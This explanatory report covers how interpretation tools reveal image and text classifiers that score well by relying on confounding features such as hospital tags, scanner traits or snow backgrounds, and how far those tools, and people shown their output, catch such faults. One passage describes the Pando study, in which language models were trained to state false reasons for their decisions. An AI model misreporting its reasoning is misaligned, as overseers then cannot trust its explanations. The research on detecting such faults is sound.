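# Using explanations to reject or repair a model that relies on confounding features, is too uncertain, or decides unfairly

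## Why a model that tests well may be unfit for use, and what interpretation tools show

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Developers give it past cases with the right answers, such as chest X-rays with their diagnoses or loan applications with repayment records, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers come close to those. Such models now help assess credit, advise on bail and diagnose disease. As of 2024, 71% of US hospitals reported using predictive AI integrated with their record systems, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*.

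The deployer is the person or organisation that decides whether to use a model, and may also have built it. It usually relies on a test score. Interpretation tools, meaning any methods that show what a model's output depends on, give the deployer a different kind of evidence. A tool's result for a given case is called an explanation. Explanations matter most when a model scores well but is still unfit for use.

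### How a bad model gets a good score

Training data are the examples a model learns from. Held-out test data are cases that developers exclude from training and use afterwards to estimate how well the model will do on new cases. Deployment data are the cases the model receives once it is in use, which may come from next year's patients or another hospital's scanner.

A model that has only memorised its training cases will fail a test on held-out data. But developers usually create the test set by randomly splitting one collection, so any quirk of that collection appears in both the training and test sets. If the X-rays of sick patients happen to carry a certain mark, a model can pass the test by relying on the mark and ignoring the lungs. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* gives this as the reason developers often overlook poor performance on data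 from elsewhere.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a hospital prints a small tag on X-rays from a ward where most patients have pneumonia. The tag "agrees" with the diagnosis when a sick patient has it or a healthy patient lacks it. A model is right 99% of the time when the tag agrees and 49% of the time when it does not. In a test set of 1,000 X-rays from this hospital, the tag agrees in 900, and the model gets 891 of those right. It also gets 49 of the other 100 right, so its accuracy is 94%, a score that would please most people. At a new hospital, the tag agrees in only half the cases. The same model then gets 495 + 245 = 740 out of 1,000 right, or 74%. If *p* is the share of cases where the tag agrees, accuracy is 0.49 + 0.5*p*, so every ten-point fall in agreement lowers accuracy by five points.

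The 94% was misleading even at the first hospital, where the model was right only about half the time for one patient in ten. Researchers therefore look at worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in whichever group the model handles worst, such as sick patients without the tag. Here it is 49% or lower at both hospitals. But computing it requires a record of which X-rays carry the tag, and nobody keeps one before suspecting the tag.

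Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained a model with this fault. They used microscope images of tissue with and without breast cancer from two hospitals, one whose images look pink and one whose images look more purple. They selected the images so that colour matched the diagnosis in 98% of cases. The model scored 99.0% on held-out images with the same pattern. On a test set with equal numbers of each combination of colour and diagnosis, it scored 55.3% overall and 9.2% on its worst combination.

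That pattern was deliberate and extreme, but Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found one that nobody had planned, in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% were positive for pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% were. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The model's AUC was 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the same two sources and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Ranking patients only by which hospital they came from gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test.

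Zech and colleagues then resampled the data to vary how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia. With pneumonia equally common at both sources, the AUC was 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. With pneumonia at 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the other source, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the pooled test but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the Indiana figures are uncertain and the drop from 0.732 to 0.641 could partly be chance. The widening gap between the two tests is much harder to attribute to chance.

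Deployers should test a model on data from somewhere else, but many don't. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that among 2,425 US hospitals using predictive models, 61% check accuracy on their own patients and 44% check for bias. Outside tests can reveal serious problems. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from a new source. But an outside test exposes a misleading feature only if the feature's link to the diagnosis is different in the new data. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A model that learned to spot the tube would score well at every hospital that uses chest tubes, but fail in the emergency department, where patients have not had one yet.

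### Three faults and four verdicts

The tag and the chest tube are confounding features, which correlate with the right answer in the available data but aren't a valid basis for it. A model can also be unfit because it is too uncertain for the decision it informs, or because it treats people unfairly, for instance by letting a decision depend on race or sex where the law forbids it. These faults overlap in practice. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) points out that the confounding feature is often a sensitive trait that correlates with disease prevalence.

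A deployer can use the model as it stands, use it with limits, repair it, or reject it. One limit might be to use the model only at the hospital that tested it. Another might be the reject option described in *Identifying Spurious Correlations and Correcting them with an Explanation-based Learning* (Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee, 2022), which withholds a prediction when the model's certainty is low. To repair a model that relies on the tag, the deployer might blank the tag out of the training images and train the model again.

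The score alone is a poor guide to the right verdict. A deployer that sees 74% at the new hospital knows something is wrong, but the cause could be the tag, a different scanner or a different mix of patients, and each calls for a different response. Confining the model to the first hospital would still leave one in ten patients there with predictions no better than chance, though it would look sensible to anyone who had seen only the 94% and the 74%.

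### The families of tools

*Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models* (Adebayo, 2022) cites a review that counted about 46 interpretation tools for images alone. Interpretation tools in general fall into a few families, which differ in what the user has to supply and what the tool returns.

Feature attribution takes a model and one case, and gives a score to each part of the case, such as each entry in a patient's record or each pixel of an X-ray. Suppose a model rates pneumonia risk from two features, a shadow on the lung and the hospital tag. Its output is 0.1 for a patient with neither, 0.3 with the shadow alone, 0.5 with the tag alone and 0.9 with both. The tag's contribution depends on the order in which the features are added. If the shadow is added first, it contributes 0.2 and the tag contributes 0.6, but if the tag is added first, each contributes 0.4. Averaging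 the two orders gives the shadow 0.3 and the tag 0.5, which together account for the whole rise of 0.8. This average is called the Shapley value and comes from game theory. A tool called SHAP approximates it. Other methods measure how steeply the output changes as each pixel changes (the gradient), or pass the output back through the model layer by layer to assign each pixel a share. For images, the result is usually a heat map.

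A heat map shows where in a picture the evidence lies, so it helps less with something spread over the whole picture, such as a colour cast. Concept directions suit that case better. A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers, called activations, on the way to an answer. The user supplies some inputs that contain a concept and some that don't, and a simple classifier finds the boundary that best separates their activations. The direction at right angles to that boundary represents the concept. The method then measures sensitivity, which is how fast the output rises as the activations move along that direction. Delzer and Bender warn that the examples should all come from one class. If every tagged X-ray comes from a sick patient and every untagged one from a healthy patient, the direction will mix the tag with the disease. The user also has to think of the concept beforehand,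 which limits the method when nobody suspects the fault.

Another family of tools takes a model, its training data and one test case, and ranks the training examples by their influence on the model's prediction for that case. The direct way to measure influence is to delete each example and retrain, but this is impractical with a large dataset, so influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. Adebayo mentions a face-recognition model that labeled any picture with a pink background as Tony Blair, because the training set contained a single photograph of Blair in front of one. A good ranking for one of those pictures should put that photograph near the top.

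A counterfactual explanation is the smallest realistic change to an input that would change the model's output, such as a higher income on a loan application or a different mouth on a face. The change must be realistic because faint noise can also flip a model's decision, but a person looking at the noise learns nothing about what the model relies on. Delzer and Bender give an example for a model that sorts smiling from unsmiling faces in images with a watermark in the corner. The explanation tool was supposed to turn an unsmiling face into a smiling one, but it made the watermark bolder and left the mouth unchanged.

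Glass-box models need no separate tool, because they are simple enough to read. One common design gives each feature its own curve (risk against age, risk against blood pressure) and adds up the values. The reader can see every curve, so one labelled "tag" would be hard to miss. However, more complex models often predict better. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) gives this as the reason most research goes into explaining models after training. A glass-box model is also readable only if its features have meaningful names, which individual pixels lack.

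Sparse autoencoders are trained on a large set of a model's activations and split them into many features, only a few of which are active for any one input. A person or another model then looks at the inputs that activate each feature and tries to name it. Unlike concept directions, this method does not require the user to know which concept to look for in advance, but the names given to the features are guesses.

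Steering takes a direction from either of these methods, changes the model's activations along it while the model runs, and returns the altered output. Delzer and Bender tested a version called P-ClArC, which replaces an image's value along the confounding direction with the average value for images without the confounding feature. They used it for repair, but the same operation works as a test. If removing "tag" changes the diagnosis, something along that direction was affecting it.

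### What a deployer can see

A hospital that buys a model often sees only its outputs, such as a diagnosis for an X-ray and perhaps a probability. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls this black-box access. It distinguishes this from white-box access, which includes the model's weights, activations and gradients, and from "outside-the-box" access, which covers things like documentation and training data. A buyer with only black-box access can't use many interpretation tools.

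| Family | Does it work through outputs alone? | What else it may need |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Yes, for tools that alter the input and watch the output | Gradients or activations, for many heat-map methods |
| Concept directions | No | Activations, gradients and labelled examples of the concept |
| Influential training examples | No | Gradients and the training data |
| Counterfactual explanations | Sometimes, by trial and error | Gradients, for many image methods |
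| Glass-box models | Only in part | The curves themselves |
| Sparse autoencoders | No | Activations from a very large number of inputs |
| Steering | No | The ability to change activations while the model runs |

Researchers are trying to overcome some of these limits. *UNBOX* (2026), for example, describes in words what each class of an image model responds to, using only output probabilities.

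Sources disagree about how much a buyer loses by having only black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats such access as the minimum for a useful audit and reasonably argues that repeated queries show how the system actually behaves. Casper and colleagues put more weight on what queries miss, since a finite number of them can prove that a fault exists but can't rule one out. They add that explanations drawn from outputs often misidentify the features that cause a decision, and that a dishonest vendor can rig them.

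*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) found that tools for examining a model's internals helped only a little, at best, in predicting its decisions. The researchers trained 720 copies of a small language model, each to follow a hidden rule over ten named fields, in tasks such as deciding whether to buy a car. A second AI system saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes along with the results of one interpretation tool, and had to predict the rest. It got 75.0% right from the decisions alone, 79.7% with the best gradient-based attribution, and 74.9% with sparse autoencoder features. Asking the model for its reasons beat every tool, at 81.8%, when the researchers had trained it to state its real rule. When they had trained it to state a false one, the second system got 73.1% right, slightly less than from the decisions alone.

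A deployer worried about a hospital tag mostly wants to know whether the model uses the tag at all. On that narrower question, access to the model's internals brought a gain larger than five points. Zhong and colleagues also scored how well the second system named the fields in the rule, counting both missed fields and wrong ones. Gradient-based attribution raised that score from 61.6 to 78.4 out of 100. These were small models with tidy planted rules, so the figures may not carry over to a commercial system, but they do suggest that a buyer should ask for gradients before anything more elaborate.

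A hospital may be able to have a vendor's model examined with interpretation tools without the vendor handing over the model. Casper and colleagues describe how auditors could run their own tools on a model through an interface that does not let them copy it, and a hospital could require this in its contract. If the vendor refuses, the hospital can still cover the tag on a few hundred of its own X-rays and count how many diagnoses change.

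## What it is to rely on a confounding feature, and how reliance is diagnosed

A hospital can test whether a model uses the tag printed on its X-rays by covering the tag and counting how many diagnoses change, but this test does not show whether the model is wrong to use it. A diagnosis should clearly not depend on a printed tag. It is harder to judge whether it should depend on a patient's age or the urgency of a doctor's request, and researchers define confounding features in ways that give different answers.

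### Three definitions of a confounding feature

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, count a feature as confounding if it carries information about the output but has "no meaningful connection" to the process that generates the data. In their example, a model judges bone maturity from X-rays of children's hands, and the confounding feature is a hospital tag on the X-ray, which has nothing to do with how bones grow. They rightly add that an expert in the field must ultimately decide such cases, but this makes the definition no more precise than the expert's idea of "meaningful".

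Delzer and Bender count a feature as confounding if it correlates with the target but has no causal link to it. This test is hard to apply to one of their own datasets, which contains microscope images of ovarian follicles, the small sacs in which eggs mature. The model has to tell resting follicles from growing ones, and the correct criterion is the number of cell layers. But growing follicles also tend to be bigger. In the dataset, 776 of the 931 resting follicles are small, and 459 of the 576 growing ones are large. Delzer and Bender treat size as the confounding feature, though a growing follicle is presumably large because it has grown, which looks like a causal link. Size is a bad criterion because biologists don't define the stages by it, and because a model that used size alone would get 272 of the 1,507 follicles wrong.

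Another approach tests only whether the correlation changes from one setting to another. Delzer and Bender describe a family of training methods based on this idea, which look for features that stay informative in the same way across data from different sources. For instance, snow would fail this test in the classifier that identified wolves by the snow behind them. Anyone with data from two places can run the test without consulting an expert, but it passes some confounding features and rejects some valid ones. The chest tube passes because its link to a collapsed lung holds at every hospital that uses one. Fever is a valid sign of influenza, but it fails because it points to influenza much more strongly in winter than in summer.

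### Predicting, encoding and relying

All of these definitions are hard to apply to hip fracture detection. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained a model on 17,587 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, about 3% of which showed a fracture. Its AUC was 0.78. They also had records of each patient (age, sex, body mass index, pain, a recent fall) and of how the hospital handled the case, such as which scanner took the X-ray and whether the doctor marked the order as a priority. These records let them separate three claims that are easily confused.

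A feature's ability to predict the label is a property of the data. The hospital-process records alone predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, higher than the image model's.

A model encodes a feature if someone can predict the feature from its activations, but this is weak evidence that the model uses the feature for anything. Badgeley and colleagues could identify the scanner model from the activations for an X-ray with an AUC of 1.00, and the priority mark with an AUC of 0.79. They could predict all 20 variables they tried, including fracture, to some degree. The network that produced these activations had learned from everyday photographs, and the researchers retrained only its final layer, so it encoded the scanner before anyone had trained it to find fractures.

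A model relies on a feature if changing that feature alone changes the model's output. Covering a tag on an image tests for reliance on the tag, but this doesn't work for a scanner, which leaves traces throughout the image. Badgeley and colleagues therefore changed the test set, pairing each of its 207 fracture X-rays with a fracture-free X-ray from a patient with similar records. The records no longer predict fractures in this matched set, so a model that relies on them loses its advantage.

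| How the researchers chose the fracture-free X-rays | AUC of the image model |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all five patient traits | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient traits and hospital process | 0.52 |

Once patient traits and hospital process no longer predicted fractures, the model performed close to chance, with an AUC of 0.52 (95% interval 0.46 to 0.58). Matching on age and sex alone made almost no difference to its performance, so a team that had checked only those two would have passed the model.

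Balancing is a less direct test than editing a picture, because X-rays of people who resemble fracture patients might be harder to read. Results from a second hip-fracture model, built at the University of Adelaide, make that explanation less likely. Its AUC was 0.99, and it stayed at 0.99 when Badgeley and colleagues balanced its test set in the same way, though with fewer variables on record. The Adelaide model first cropped each X-ray to the hip joint, which removed anything at the edges, and then processed it at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels rather than 299 by 299. It also had about twice as many training examples, and fractures were four times as common among them. Any of these differences could explain why it learned to find fractures and the Mount Sinai model did not.

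Not all of the Mount Sinai features are clearly confounding. Age weakens bones and falls break them, so both have a causal and obviously meaningful link to fractures. A doctor may mark an order as a priority because she suspects a fracture. The test of changing correlations would classify the scanner and perhaps the priority mark as confounding, since their links to fractures depend on how one hospital sorts its patients, but it would not classify age that way. Even so, the model is of little use to a radiologist, who already knows the patient's age and that she fell.

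It could even do harm, because the radiologist may count the same fact twice. Suppose 3% of patients have a fracture and a recent fall multiplies the odds by four. A patient who fell then has an 11% chance of a fracture. If the model's score already reflects the fall and the radiologist, thinking the score comes from the bone, multiplies the odds by four again, the estimate rises to 33%. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this mistake with a formula that treated the image score and the patient's records as independent evidence. The formula reached an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that combined the two properly and 0.79 for the records alone. The loss is small, but AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients, and double counting mostly distorts the probabilities.

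They also point out that a system working without a doctor could benefit from the same features. A feature can therefore be a valid basis for one use of a model but not for another. The definition that best fits all these cases depends on use. A confounding feature is one that is associated with the right answer in the available data but is not a valid basis for the decision the model is meant to inform. An expert must still say what is valid, but that question is narrower than whether a connection is "meaningful", and a deployer ought to be able to answer it.

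### A score for reliance

For a feature that someone can add to an input, Adebayo and colleagues measure reliance with what they call the spurious score. They take inputs that lack the feature and that the model does not assign to the class linked with it. They add the feature and count how many inputs move to that class. For a model *f*, a feature *c* and its linked class *j*, the score is

P( *f*(*x* + *c*) = *j*, given that *f*(*x*) ≠ *j* ).

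In one experiment, Adebayo and colleagues pasted a tag reading "MGH" onto the hand X-rays of all the children below puberty and trained a model on the resulting dataset. To see how such a model is scored, suppose it assigns 400 of 500 untagged X-rays to older age groups. If pasting the tag onto those 400 moves 352 of them to the pre-puberty group, the score is 352/400, or 0.88. Adebayo and colleagues call a model "spurious" if it scores above 0.85 for any of the planted features, and "normal" if it scores below 0.1 for all of them and in every class.

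Those cut-offs suit an experiment that needs clear cases, but a deployer will also encounter models that score in between. A score of 0.4 would mean that the tag overrides the evidence for two patients in five, and it is hard to call such a model normal.

The score also measures only the effect of adding the tag. A model that diagnoses pneumonia only when it finds both a shadow on the lung and the hospital tag would score close to zero, because adding the tag to healthy patients' X-rays changes nothing, even though removing it from sick patients' X-rays would flip every diagnosis. A hospital should therefore test both adding and removing the tag. It should also paste in a neutral patch of the same size for comparison, because any odd object in a picture may change a few answers.

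The bigger limitation is that somebody has to suspect the tag before they can paste it anywhere.

### How clustering found the tag in the horse pictures

In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found a tag that nobody had suspected. The title refers to Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was responding to his questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when he did not see a face. Researchers now use his name for models that reach correct answers by relying on the wrong cue.

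By coincidence the model in question was supposed to recognise horses. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers had used for years as a benchmark. One was a neural network. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of the image and draws a linear boundary between the summaries. According to the supplement to *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors*, the two scored almost the same on horses, with an average precision of 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector model. (Average precision summarises how well a model ranks pictures with a horse above pictures without one.)

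The diagnosis began with heat maps for many images, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, one of the methods that pass the output back through the model. At every layer, it divides each unit's score among the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit has a score of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. The total score stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the original output.

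Looking through these maps by hand is slow and unreliable. About a fifth of the horse photographs carried a copyright tag, so a person who opened five maps at random would have a one-in-three chance of seeing no tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues automated the search with Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy. It shrinks all the heat maps to the same small size and measures how similar each pair is. It treats the maps as a network, with strong ties between similar maps, and looks for groups with many strong ties inside them and few between them. The calculation produces a list of numbers called eigenvalues, and a large jump in the list suggests how many groups there are. A person then looks at a few examples from each group.

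SpRAy clusters heat maps rather than photographs, so two pictures that look completely different can land in the same group if the model's evidence comes from the same corner in both. For the Fisher vector model's horse images, SpRAy found four groups. The evidence came from the horse and rider in one group, from hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and from the copyright tag in the remaining two, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones.

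A heat map that highlights the tag suggests that the model relies on it but doesn't prove it, because the map may highlight the tag simply because the tag is a sharp, high-contrast object. Adebayo and colleagues compared heat maps of tagged images with an ideal map that marks only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For the hand X-rays, simple gradient maps scored 0.65 when the model relied on the tag and 0.56 when it did not. On a dog-breed task the order was reversed, with 0.71 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the one that ignored it.

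Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the pictures. When they removed the tag from a photograph of a horse, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a photograph of a sports car, the Fisher vector model classified the car as a horse. These edits to individual pictures show that the tag can decide a case, but they don't measure how often it does, as a spurious score would have.

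The last step is to test the model on data from elsewhere. Lapuschkin and colleagues predict that the Fisher vector model would probably fail to detect horses in the real world. This is reasonable, although four-fifths of the horse photographs had no tag and the model still ranked horses well overall, so it must have relied heavily on riders and hurdles. These are also confounding features, and a model that relies on them might detect horses well at show-jumping events but badly in a field.

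Although the neural network was sound on horses, SpRAy also found a fault in it that the researchers had missed when they went through heat maps of all 20 classes by hand. The network accepts only square pictures, so they had padded the edges of the others. In photographs of aeroplanes the padding was usually plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected its output. This is the study's best evidence for clustering, because the researchers who missed it were experienced and were looking for exactly this kind of fault.

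### The COVID-19 models

In 2020 several groups published models that appeared to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained models the same way and analyzed them in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. The positive X-rays came from an online collection of 408 images, many of them figures from scientific papers. The negative ones came from a set of 112,120 released by a single American hospital. Every systematic difference between the two sources therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly.

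DeGrave and colleagues began with outside data, which is where the horse study had ended. The X-rays on which the models lost half their performance came from the Valencia region of Spain. Models trained on the Spanish X-rays also did worse on the original data, even though their positive and negative training images came from the same region. The researchers tested two other explanations. One was that the network was too complex, but much simpler models did no better on outside data. The other was that the positive label meant something different in Spain, where it came from laboratory tests and some patients' lungs may have looked normal. The gap remained when they relabelled the Spanish X-rays to count as positive only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

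The heat maps sometimes marked the lungs, where a radiologist would look. They also marked the letters that technicians place on an X-ray to show left and right, arrows left over from the published figures, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart.

DeGrave and colleagues then trained an image generator to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and the reverse. The generator made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as real disease and recovery would, but it also repeatedly added or removed the left-right markers and changed the brightness of the borders. These changes show how the two sets of X-rays differ, so they are evidence that the markers predict the label, but not that any classifier relies on them. The researchers then gave the altered X-rays to their classifiers, which reliably assigned them to the new class. Most of what the classifiers relied on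 was therefore among the features the generator had changed, though those features could have been the lungs, the markers or both.

Manual edits distinguished the two. In one pair of X-rays, the researchers swapped the left-right markers between the positive and the negative image and changed nothing else. The negative patient's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million, enough to raise a probability of 0.1% to 99.9%. The positive patient's log odds fell by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive patient's odds as much as swapping the markers did, and only about four raised the negative patient's odds more.

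They ran a similar test on posture. In the positive X-rays the shoulders tended to sit at the very top of the picture, and in the negative ones slightly lower. Moving the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners multiplied the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about 700.

The half of the performance that remained in Spain did not necessarily come from the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues found that posture differed between positive and negative patients in the Spanish data too, and that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, equally well in both datasets. If more men than women test positive in both places, a model can use sex as a clue and still pass the outside test. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from genuine signs of disease. The edits and the outside test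 together strongly support this, though neither measures the share.

A later paper, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, describes a way to check data for confounding features before anyone trains a diagnostic model. It uses "detectives", networks that each respond to one kind of feature, such as the sharpness of an image. If a detective can tell positive from negative X-rays, its feature predicts the label in that dataset. Sharpness and contrast both predicted the label in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither did in three collections curated by medical professionals. Such checks are useful when choosing training data, but a clean result covers only the features for which someone has built a detective. A test for sharpness, for example, doesn't check whether left-right markers predict the label.

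### Where diagnosis stands in 2025 and 2026

The horse and COVID-19 models were small by current standards, but *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in foundation models, which learn from enormous mixed collections of data before being adapted to a task. It cites studies of pathology foundation models that encode differences between scanners and between laboratories' ways of preparing tissue. Encoding alone is weak evidence of reliance, as the hip X-ray example showed, but in these models it comes with severe losses in diagnostic accuracy. More training data does not remove the fault if the scanner is still correlated with the diagnosis in the data used to adapt the model.

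Colour casts are not all that heat maps can miss. Bender and colleagues point out that they can also miss a model's reaction to an object's size, and that they cannot highlight a missing feature, although its absence can also be evidence.

Clustering has some of these problems and others of its own. SpRAy remains the standard clustering tool, and the review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* presents it as a way to reveal patterns that ordinary validation misses. Delzer and Bender tested it on a harder task than the horse photographs. They checked whether it could label every training image as having or lacking the confounding feature, which many repair methods require. Most of their datasets had 1,000 images, including one or two rare groups of only ten images each, such as unsmiling faces with a bold watermark. The table gives the accuracy of SpRAy's labels for the group it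 labelled worst.

| Task | Confounding feature | Two rare groups | One rare group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | 81.8% | 98.4% |
| Smiling or not | Boldness of a watermark | 20.0% | No usable labels |
| Breast cancer in tissue | Colour cast of the hospital's images | 72.7%, for one class only | 64.5% |
| Blond or not | Sex | No usable labels | No usable labels |

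On the follicles, where the group sizes were those of the original data, the lowest figure was 63.4%.

The 20% comes from the ten unsmiling faces with a bold watermark. SpRAy picked out 30 faces, six of them correctly. This is a surprisingly poor result, since SpRAy became known for detecting this kind of feature. Delzer and Bender suggest two reasons. The horse pictures either had a tag or did not, whereas every face here had a watermark and only its boldness varied. Ten examples may also be too few to form a recognisable group.

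Sex is even harder for SpRAy to detect. A model can pick it up from any combination of hair, beard, chin, eyebrows and make-up, so the heat maps of two men need not look alike. The two blond-hair models did rely on sex, and got only 38.2% and 40.6% right in their worst groups, but SpRAy could not sort the images by it. A deployer who runs SpRAy and finds no suspicious cluster could therefore approve a model with the same fault.

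Even the better figures overstate how well the method works, because Delzer and Bender knew what they were looking for and tried many settings until the clusters made sense. The choice of layer mattered most, and the best layer differed between datasets. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so they drew the boundaries by hand on a plot. They doubt that someone who did not already know about the confounding feature could have got the same results.

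Some of the failures were still informative. On the tissue images, SpRAy grouped a few pictures by a black bar across them, which occurred only in healthy tissue. On the blond-hair task, it often grouped faces by background colour. Delzer and Bender had planted neither feature and had no labels to check them against, but both may well have been confounding features that the models had learned. A deployer with no particular feature in mind would want to test both by painting out the bar or changing the background and counting how many answers change.

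For a feature like sex, counterfactual explanations look more promising than clustering. Bender and colleagues describe an image generator that changes a picture of a blond woman until the classifier no longer calls her blond. Sometimes the result is a man who is still blond. A viewer can then see that the classifier relies on sex to identify blond hair, without having suspected it beforehand or having to read a heat map.

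## Whether people shown explanations reject faulty models

A generated picture can show that a hair-colour classifier relies on sex, but this helps only if the person looking at it draws that conclusion and acts on it. The case for giving explanations to deployers depends on three premises: the explanation shows the fault, the viewer recognises it as a fault, and the viewer then rejects the model or overrules its advice. Any of these can be false. A heat map may not highlight a hospital tag that the model relies on, a doctor may see the tag highlighted but not realise that it is a problem, or she may find it odd and follow the model's diagnosis anyway.

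### The wolf and husky classifier

All three premises seemed to hold in an early experiment that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) reported in *Why Should I Trust You?*. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

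The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight were correct, but the classifier mistook a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky on snow for a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with explanations and answered the questions again. The explanations came from LIME, a feature-attribution tool that hides parts of an input, records how the output changes and fits a simple model to the results. For a photograph, it displays the regions that contributed most to the prediction.

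Of the 27 students, 10 trusted the classifier before seeing the explanations and 3 trusted it afterwards. The number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25. The explanations clearly helped, though 17 students had distrusted the classifier from the start, and nearly half had guessed the flaw from the predictions alone. The experiment didn't include a sound classifier, so it can't show whether explanations would have lowered trust in a good model too.

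In another experiment, which did include a better model, Ribeiro and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to choose between two classifiers that sorted texts into Christian and atheist. One had learned from raw newsgroup messages, in which headers and authors' names reveal the class. It scored 94.0% on held-out messages but only 57.3% on websites on the two subjects. The other had learned from messages without many of those clues, and scored 88.6% and 69.0%. A deployer who relied on the test score would have picked the wrong one. The workers saw explanations from both classifiers side by side, for six texts with six highlighted words each, and were good at picking the right one. Their task was easier than most deployers' because an author's name is obviously a poor reason to call a text atheist, and because they had a second classifier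 for comparison.

### Planted faults in X-rays and dog photographs

Other researchers had found that people struggle to spot such faults, and Adebayo and colleagues tried to explain why the findings conflicted. They planted three confounding features in training images: a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. The models estimated bone maturity from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays or identified dog breeds. For each task, they trained faulty models, which had a high spurious score for a planted feature, and sound models, which had a low score for all three.

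Since they knew which models were faulty, they could check what each tool revealed. They rated the similarity between heat maps, counting 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives their results for the tag on hand X-rays, using four kinds of gradient-based heat map. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many slightly noisy copies of the image, integrated gradients adds them up along a path from a blank image to the real one, and guided backpropagation keeps only the positive signals as it works back through the model.

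| What the score measures | Which maps it compares | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection of a known tag (high is good) | Faulty model on tagged X-rays, and an ideal map marking only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Risk of missing an unknown tag (high is bad) | Faulty and sound models, on X-rays without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
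| Risk of a false alarm (high is bad) | Faulty and sound models, on tagged X-rays | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |

When the tag is in the picture and the model relies on it, all four maps mark it fairly well. Guided backpropagation marks it best, but it also has the highest false-alarm score, and its maps look much the same for a sound model as for a faulty one.

A deployer who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at X-rays that lack it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heat maps then do not reveal the fault. Their scores support this less well than one would expect, because 0.35 to 0.39 is weak similarity on their own scale, so the faulty model's maps look quite different from the sound model's. The conclusion is still plausible, because a heat map cannot mark a tag that isn't in the image, and a deployer normally has no second model for comparison.

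Heat maps did much worse with the blurred background. Even when the hand X-rays were blurred and the models relied on the blur, the detection scores were only 0.13 to 0.21.

Concept directions produced fewer false alarms. Testing the tag or the stripes as a concept separated faulty models from sound ones. But this method missed the blur too, and it missed the tag when the researchers tested only the regions of the hand that a radiologist inspects, such as the wrist. For those concepts, a statistical test could not distinguish the faulty models from the sound ones.

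Rankings of influential training examples also helped only users who knew what to look for. For a tagged X-ray, a faulty model's most influential training examples tended to have tags too, but a user had to choose a tagged X-ray to see this. A common quality check counts how many of the top-ranked examples belong to the same class as the test image, and a higher count is supposed to be better. This check was misleading, because the faulty models scored higher on it than the sound ones.
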